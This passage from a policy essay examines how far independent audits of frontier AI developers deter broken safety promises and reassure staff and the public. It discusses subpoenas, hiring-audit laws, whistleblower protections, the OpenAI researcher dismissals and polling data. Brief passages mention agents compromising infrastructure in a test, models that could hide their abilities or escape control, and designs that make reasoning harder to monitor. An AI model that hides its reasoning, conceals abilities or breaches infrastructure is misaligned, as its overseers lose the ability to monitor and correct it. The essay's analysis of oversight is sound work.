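The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a company can withhold information even from an investigator with subpoena power, at least for a while. An auditor's unredacted report, kept for years as Illinois will require, would give such an investigator a specific document to demand.

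The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them. Courts can instead count each misleading communication as a violation, as they did in a California case about pelvic mesh implants, in which Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million. The court orders could matter more to OpenAI than either sum, since they could change how it tests models. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

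### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when nobody enforces an audit requirement. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

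The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rough warning of discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using software that scores badly. It imposes penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation for failing to carry out the audit or give the required notices.

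In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit might use no such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply or might be ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell which, and the researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

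Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them and publish nothing. If they did, the public record would look reassuring because the worst results were missing.

The city relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know what software has rejected them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such software, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

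Those 17 cases suggest that the city's own review missed most of the problems. They can't show how many employers would have complied under stricter enforcement, because neither the study nor the comptroller's report compared the city with a stricter one.

Illinois has avoided one of New York City's mistakes by basing its audit duty on a developer's revenue and how much computation it used to train a model, which leaves less room for a company to exempt itself. The law will also cover only a handful of large companies, so officials should notice if one doesn't publish a report. They could still repeat the city's other mistake by filing the reports without checking them. An attorney general's office without AI specialists may struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

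### Publicity, insurance and liability

An audit can be useful even without penalties. OpenAI says it repaired weaknesses in its monitoring after outsiders reported them, and Anthropic revised a risk report while METR was reviewing it, though no law required either change. A developer that has made an honest mistake will often want to correct it. But those corrections cost little compared with delaying a valuable model, and it is harder for an audit alone to hold a developer to a promise it would profit from breaking.

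Let G be the developer's gain from the breach and s the chance that somebody establishes it. Let F be the fine and R the other losses, including lost customers, higher premiums and damages. Breaking the promise pays if

G > s × (F + R)

In a hypothetical example, launching two weeks early is worth $50 million to a developer, and an auditor has a 50% chance of proving that the developer skipped a promised test to do so. With a fine of $1 million, the other losses would have to exceed $99 million to make keeping the promise the better choice. The Illinois fine would hardly affect the decision. A fine of $300 million would make keeping the promise the better choice even if customers and insurers did not react.

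**Publicity** could produce losses of that size if customers cared enough. Desai points out that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know which safeguards an assessor examined and what the assessment excluded. A bank with that information could refuse to renew its contract or insist on fixes first. But switching suppliers is expensive, and the new one may have no better record.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and traced much of that fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades appeared. Restaurants may have improved their scores without making their customers much healthier. A frontier developer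 could fix whatever its published audit measures without reducing the larger danger.

Insurers can demand changes before any harm occurs. Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s, because an explosion would cost it money. Desai describes a similar new service for AI that combines an accountants' examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that donates to AVERI, helped create it.

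Insurance works best when losses are common enough for insurers to estimate and small enough for them to cover. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping their developers' control, and the worst losses could exceed any insurer's funds. An insurer that caps its payout also has no financial reason to try to prevent harm above the cap.

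**Liability** reaches further, since a court can make a developer pay people who were never its customers. An audit report that the developer ignored would be strong evidence of negligence. This gives developers a reason to fix what auditors find, but also a reason to avoid commissioning audits or to keep the auditor's questions narrow. Requiring audits by law would prevent developers from avoiding them. Liability also depends on someone being harmed, so it would not apply if the imaginary developer's late test injured nobody, even though the same habit might lead to a disaster the following year.

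These pressures can add to each other, but I doubt they are enough without a regulator when a breach is profitable and has not yet hurt anyone. The regulator would need more than larger fines, because if the only offence is breaking one's own framework, a larger fine gives developers a stronger reason to write a weaker framework. A law with serious penalties should therefore also set some minimum requirements, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before staff use it.

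Developers don't have to wait for such a law. The imaginary developer could have written into its promise that if an auditor finds staff using an untested model, they lose access to it until the board's safety committee has seen the results and published its decision. The company would then lose some working time after every breach, even if the breach turned out to be harmless.

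## Whether audits reassure employees

Employees can check an auditor's report against what they have seen themselves, and a mistake on a point they know about will make them doubt the rest. If the auditor reports that the imaginary developer tested every model on time, a customer may feel reassured. But the engineer who mentioned over lunch that a manager knew about the late hacking test will realize that the auditor either missed the breach or agreed to leave it out.

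But employees see only part of the company. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control highly capable AI. Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had left "after struggling to get the resources they needed". A researcher on that team could see that it was short of resources. She could not see whether OpenAI as a whole was keeping its promise of 20% of computing power for safety, but an auditor with the company's records could have told her.

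Staff bear some responsibility for what their company builds, and they can act on unfavorable audit findings by refusing a task or resigning. Many own shares, which gives them a reason to believe favorable findings.

Employees are also an auditor's best source. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them and auditors about 10%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed because they had spoken up.

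### What staff could gain

An audit could confirm that leaders keep their safety promises, which matters most to employees who took the job because of those promises. It could also give staff a safe way to raise concerns. For example, an engineer could report a late test to someone who doesn't answer to her manager.

Audits can also protect employees from pressure to approve a release. In 2024, some OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of its new model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A tester in that position can tell her manager that the auditor will ask why the tests took only a week. This is easier than refusing on her own authority, but it works only if her manager can't keep the test records from the auditor.

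An audit can provide one of these benefits without the others. Apollo might use OpenAI's training records to confirm a claim without hearing from any worried employees. An evaluator who listens to staff in confidence may have no influence over the launch date.

### Letters, resignations and donations

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote, as quoted by The Verge Today. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, a role that an embedded evaluator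 could now fill.

The letter shows that some staff wanted a safe channel well before embedded evaluators existed, but thirteen people are too few to show how common that wish was. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed it, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He had already left the company when he said this.

Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. It was published in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories including herself and guessed that they made up 8–10% of frontier developers' staff, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 staff.

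If the signatories meant what they signed, at least that share of staff wanted a slowdown. The other 90% may have disagreed, never seen the letter or worried about their careers. The letter also concerned the pace of the whole industry, so an employee could trust her own managers and still sign because she feared what their competitors would do.

Resigning is usually a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is stronger evidence that a person is sincere. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. A few days earlier, he had read METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, a careful outside review of another developer, and it alarmed him. He called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street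 Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times.

Other departures have less to do with audits. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that a researcher left OpenAI early in 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Around the same time, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. People who leave over safety are probably more worried than those who stay, so their departures are a poor guide to what the average employee believes.

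The current and former employees who donated to AVERI must have thought auditing was worth funding. But nobody has published how many donated, and some may want more audits because the existing ones don't reassure them.

A survey could better show whether audits reassure employees, but no frontier developer is known to have asked a representative sample of its staff whether they trust its safety promises and published the results. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, but about what a model could do. A developer could ask randomly chosen staff the same few questions before and after an audit, including whether they would tell the auditor about a broken promise. An outside body would need to collect the answers, since employees who distrust their managers may not say so in a survey their managers run.

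### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. People familiar with the matter told the paper that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said only that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

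All three had been pressing for models that people can monitor. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the written reasoning that lets people see how a model reaches its decisions. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that would produce less of this written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a similar one. Balesni says he discussed the OpenAI draft with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

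Meanwhile OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt was working on that investigation under contract to METR. Korbak told colleagues he was worried that METR would get too little access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

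On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

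The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, according to TechCrunch's report as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, and CNBC reported its claim of a "significant breach of trust". The two sides disagree on most of what matters:

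| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI cited their contact with outside safety groups. They believe that their safety work was the real reason | The three broke policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in dealing with outside evaluators |
| Sharing of secrets | None of them gave company secrets to outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information, which the company has not described in public |
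| Permission for the contact | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says that he had authorisation to speak with Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason for the firings |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She opened one message by mistake and reported it, having asked for her access to be removed almost a year before | The access itself was not a problem |

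Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only orally and without details, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's later statement that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI also said that it generally keeps employment matters private, is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

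Both accounts are plausible. A company investigating a serious leak would be suspicious of staff who had sent disappearing messages to the man it suspected. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but they also removed evidence that might have cleared him. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny at once. If the problem with Wang wasn't her access to the executive's email, the company hasn't said what it was.

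Mowshowitz judged that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he says it was for taking security concerns to the board. That history makes the researchers' account more plausible, but it can't show what was on their phones.

### What fear does to an audit

Korbak told the Journal that people still at OpenAI had said they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The three wrote in the open letter that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal before the firings. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that "employees are now unclear on where they stand". These are second-hand reports from people in dispute with the company. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's current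 staff had not commented at all, but they might have been silent because of loyalty or legal advice as well as fear.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI was right about all three. Colleagues can see that two of the three had worked closely with outside evaluators, but they can't see the evidence behind the dismissals, so they have to decide without it.

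An invented example shows how much fear and limited access to staff could matter. Five employees know that the company skipped a promised test, and each has a 30% chance of telling the auditor. If they decide independently, the chance that the auditor hears from at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the figure falls to 23%. If nobody is afraid but the developer lets the auditor speak to only one of the five, it is 30%. Real employees don't decide independently, because the same news frightens all of them, so they are likely to fall silent together.

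Fear also weakens a favourable report. A reader might start out 70% confident that the company kept its promise and assume that staff never report a breach that didn't happen. If the auditor interviews all five and hears of no breach, the reader's confidence should rise to 93% at the company where people talk, but only to 75% at the frightened one. Both reports could be worded identically, so auditors should say how freely staff seemed to speak. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Under that agreement, Apollo could publish how many employees it asked to interview, how many OpenAI approved and how many agreed to talk.

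### What garment workers tell inspectors

For decades, clothing brands have paid inspectors to interview factory workers. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) described factories that coached workers on what to tell auditors. Another drawback of interviewing workers on the premises is that supervisors can see who goes in and how long they stay.

Who asks the questions also seems to matter. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that all-male teams reported fewer violations. Workers, many of whom are women, may have spoken less freely to these teams, though the audit records can't establish that.

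The best evidence on what makes workers speak up comes from an experiment at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by telephone about harassment by their managers. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. For other workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded complaint no longer proved that the worker had made one.

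Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, to about 6%, and reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, to about 7%, after correcting for the false complaints. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out which team a worker belonged to made a significant difference. The workers apparently needed to be able to deny having complained.

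An auditor could use the same method to ask a developer's staff whether they had seen anyone skip a required safety test that year. If r is the share of recorded "yes" answers and g is the chance that the survey changes a "no" to a "yes", then

true share = (r − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose the survey randomly changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes" and records 240 "yes" answers from 1,000 employees. The estimated share who actually answered "yes" is (0.24 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 5%, and random error would usually be no more than about three percentage points. With only 16 employees, the error could easily exceed 20 points, so the method suits a whole company better than a small team.

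The auditor would learn from the survey that something was wrong, but not which test the company had skipped or who had decided to skip it, and would still need records or a witness. AI researchers are also better paid than garment workers and can find new jobs more easily, so they may be less afraid. But a researcher may have a large sum in unvested shares and work in a field where a handful of companies do most of the hiring.

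### Legal protection in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

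The second condition makes the law useful for safety commitments, because the Act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If the imaginary developer's framework promised early hacking tests, a safety researcher who told the attorney general about the late test would be protected. But the Act doesn't list outside evaluators among the people she can safely tell, so if she told METR the same thing, she would have to rely on her contract, the company's goodwill or some other law. The Act also doesn't cover engineers with no responsibility for safety risks, however much they know.

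If a covered employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. That rule could decide a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the two sides give different reasons for the dismissal, but it applies only if the employee had spoken to someone on the Act's list.

Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, but these reports still go to the company. The legislature could address this by adding qualified outside auditors to the list of recipients to whom staff can report with legal protection. Federal law already lets workplace safety inspectors question employees in private and forbids employers from retaliating against workers who report hazards.

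### Terms that would let staff speak

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. However, Korbak objected to the assessors' limited access, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Like the people who signed the letters, these critics are not a representative sample, but they know better than most outsiders what an approved list of interviewees would leave out.

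METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, but these would work only if being interviewed didn't identify someone as a source. If an auditor calls in only the person who knows about the late test, her manager will guess who talked. If the auditor also interviews 40 people chosen at random from the full staff list, her interview won't stand out. The false complaints protected the workers in Bangladesh in much the same way. Apollo's terms at OpenAI make sources harder to protect, because OpenAI learns whenever an employee it hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo. Apollo may also be unable to publish what an employee told it without OpenAI's attestation, and requesting that attestation could expose the source if only two engineers knew the fact. Apollo would do better to find a record of the fact before asking.

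OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams in many cases, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI. In those cases, it could reject someone like Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired. OpenAI may have good security reasons for rejecting a particular person, but staff are unlikely to confide in a team they think their managers picked.

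Companies should put employees' permission to speak in writing. The open letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Such rules should list the permitted topics and messaging apps, state whether employees may use disappearing messages, and name someone who will answer questions about unclear cases in writing. They would also protect the company, since an employee who ignored a clear rule could hardly claim to have misunderstood it.

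Anthropic has partly done this by telling staff what they may share with METR, with an exception for model architecture. The dispute at OpenAI shows why that exception matters. An Anthropic employee who feared that a new design would hide a model's reasoning might need approval before explaining the problem to METR. Anthropic could let staff tell METR that a design would make models harder to monitor, as long as they don't describe how the design works.

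A promise not to retaliate is hard to believe if only the company judges whether the promise was kept. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the evidence against its researchers private, but its remaining staff can't tell. The company could agree in advance that if it dismisses anyone who has dealt with an auditor in the past year, an outside employment lawyer will examine the evidence in confidence. The lawyer would publish only whether contact with the auditor played a part in the dismissal. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a finding that it played no part would have reassured employees more than any public statement.

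Staff also need to hear what the auditor found. They can safely read more than the public can, so a developer could give them a version of the report with only the most sensitive details removed. The engineer could then check whether it mentions the late test and, if it doesn't, tell the auditor before the audit team leaves. Auditors should invite corrections directly from employees, without going through managers, and set a deadline for sending them. If she reported the delay and never hears what came of it, she is unlikely to report another problem.

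## Whether audits reassure users and the public

Few people outside a developer will read an audit of it. The public hears about audits through the news, if at all, yet frontier AI affects people whether or not they use it. People who use ChatGPT or Claude every day know the product well, but they can't learn from using it whether the company guards its model weights. A bank that buys AI, however, can ask for the report, pay someone to read it and refuse to sign a contract until the developer answers its questions.

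### What pollsters asked

Most of the polling on this subject covers only Americans, and campaign groups that want stricter rules paid for some of it. These groups include Demand Progress (2025), the AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose poll appeared in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Other polls come from polling firms. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports one that the company sponsored. On 1 October 2026, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* reported that a vast majority wanted AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة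 على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives figures from a Quinnipiac University poll.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | US adults, April–May 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Demand Progress | 2,000 US adults, published October 2025 | Should companies have to "prove their systems are safe" before release? | Yes 76%, no 12% |
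| Americans for Responsible Innovation, in The Hill | Republican voters, published May 2026 | Should testing be mandatory, voluntary or neither? | Mandatory 71%, voluntary 17%, neither 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Do you support mandatory safety testing before release? | Support 71%, oppose 13% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Should "independent, third-party evaluators" have to review the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
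| Quinnipiac, in El Balad | Americans, published autumn 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86% |

Public support for oversight varies with the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute asked about oversight in eight ways and found support of between 59% and 78%. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation. The lowest came from a question about a federal programme to "let government experts test the most advanced AI models before release", which described the tests as checks for national security risks.

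Verasight's 89% and 11% add up to the whole sample, so its published result doesn't show how many people were unsure. But when the same survey asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the US government more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that most claimed at least a basic understanding of AI, but few considered themselves experts. Support for outside testing is broad, but many supporters have probably never thought about what a test involves or who would pay for it.

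### Wanting an audit and being reassured by one

People may want AI audits because they distrust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies and 86% wanted independent standards, so at least 60% held both views. The poll does not show that meeting the demand would reduce the distrust.

Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest survey of trust, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. When the survey asked what would ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 29% put "independent watchdogs with real power" among their top three answers. Larger shares chose holding companies legally liable for harm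 (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%).

Three months earlier, Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, had found that 50% of Americans trusted technology companies to govern AI and 56% trusted independent experts. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so the gap between 50% and 15% trust in companies probably comes from how the questions were asked. People trusted experts more than companies in both surveys, by six points in Fathom's and 28 in the later one. Developers claiming public trust and critics disputing it could therefore each cite a survey in support.

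In Anthropic's survey, experts didn't have most people's trust either, and it isn't clear who does. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was to have a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% answered six or higher on a ten-point scale. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". The researchers treat that answer as a lack of opinion, but it could also mean that people had an opinion of everyone on the list and trusted none of them.

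A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults ended on 20 September 2026, eight days after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let in embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The share who thought AI was bad for society had risen from 36% to 39% in a month. The promises don't appear to have calmed many people, but news of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the same weeks may also have affected opinion. The embedded evaluators had yet to report anything, so the public was reacting only to the promise of an audit.

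None of these polls directly tested whether learning about an audit changes people's trust in a company. A pollster could do so by telling a random half of the sample what METR does at Anthropic, then asking everyone how much they trust the company.

### What users learn from using AI

People who use AI tend to trust it more. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 46% of users trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies. But they wanted about as much government involvement as everyone else (74% compared with 71%).

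These surveys can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more willing to use it. Wider use alone isn't enough to raise trust nationally: Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that AI use had grown over the previous year while trust in the technology had stayed low and roughly constant. Katherine Ognyanova, whose team surveyed 5,154 adults that summer, said in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) that use seems to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

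Users' experience with a model is a poor basis for judging whether its developer keeps its safety commitments. A thousand helpful answers about recipes and spreadsheets are good evidence that the next answer will be helpful, but they don't show whether the developer tested its latest model for hacking ability before its own staff used it.

Users could get more out of an audit that covered the product they use. After the Hugging Face break-in, a ChatGPT user might wonder whether the assistant on her laptop could behave like the agents in OpenAI's test. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. That is reassuring if true, but OpenAI made the measurement itself. Users would learn more if an outside evaluator repeated it than they would from a general statement that the company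 takes safety seriously.

### Experiments with labels and certificates

Several researchers have shown people an AI system with a label or certificate and measured how much they trusted it. None of the experiments below involved a frontier developer, and they used short labels or descriptions rather than an auditor's report. They are therefore only the closest available evidence.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed about 300 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them. The effect was larger when more was at stake. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In Seal We Trust?*, found no general effect. In their experiment, a seal increased trust only among participants who trusted the institution that issued it.

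*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) asked about 520 people to imagine entrusting money to an automated financial adviser. Some participants read that an agency had certified the adviser, others read that engineers had mathematically verified part of its behaviour, and the rest received no such information. The differences in trust between the groups were close to zero. In the earlier research the paper reviews, some studies found that seals on shopping websites increased trust, while others found no effect. One study suggested that labels can increase trust, but not in a system that already looks trustworthy.

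Calling an AI "trustworthy" can slightly change how people see it in ways that have little to do with safety. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used either "trustworthy" or "reliable". "Trustworthy" didn't significantly change how people judged specific driving scenarios, but it led them to expect the AI to be easier to use and to see it as more benevolent. An auditor who calls a developer "trustworthy" may therefore make it seem more benevolent without giving anyone better information about what it does.

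The kind of auditor seems to matter mainly because of what people already think of it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a set of interviews about AI labels, one participant wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others doubted that end users would care about technical measurements. On this evidence, a report from METR or Apollo would do little to reassure someone who has never heard of them, however good the work. Accenture is much better known, so its reports might be more reassuring even though it has closer commercial ties to Anthropic.

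### Expecting too much of a report

When a company collapses soon after its auditor approved the accounts, the public tends to ask how the auditor could have missed it. Sometimes the auditor was careless. But a financial audit gives only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and a company can publish honest accounts and still go bankrupt. Misunderstandings about what an audit can show are part of the expectations gap mentioned earlier.

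Brenda Porter (1993) studied the gap between what people expect of auditors and what they think auditors do, using responses from auditors and the public in New Zealand. She attributed 34% of the gap to expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, 50% to duties that auditors could reasonably perform but that no law or standard required, and only 16% to auditors doing their existing duties badly.

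The same division is useful for AI. No audit can guarantee that a model will never escape its developer's control, so people who expect that are expecting the impossible. It is reasonable to expect an auditor to check whether staff used a model before its hacking test, but that check may not be part of the auditor's job. If it is, and the auditor overlooks two conflicting dates, the auditor has done poor work. Better explanations would help with impossible expectations, and better supervision of auditors would help with poor work. Missing duties require new standards, and that part of the gap is probably large because there are so few standards for AI audits.

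METR examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research and stated in its summary that it had not assessed alignment, which includes whether the model stays within the limits its developer intended. Somebody who sees only the headline that METR evaluated the model could easily assume that METR had checked how it behaves. Public expectations may already be high. In response to Demand Progress's question, three-quarters of Americans said they want developers to "prove" their systems safe, and no auditor can confirm that a developer has done that.

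Auditors can narrow the gap by stating the most important omission next to the main conclusion. A favourable report on the imaginary developer might begin: "The company tested all nine models before staff used them. We did not assess whether the tests would detect a model that was hiding its abilities." But explanations don't close the gap completely. American accounting firms have included the phrase "reasonable assurance" in their standard report since the late 1980s, and the gap remains.

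### The seal that marked worse websites

A certificate can also mislead people because of who applies for it. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared these sites with others using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites by signing up for their emails and installing their downloads.

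| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, against 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so by the earlier probability calculation, a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

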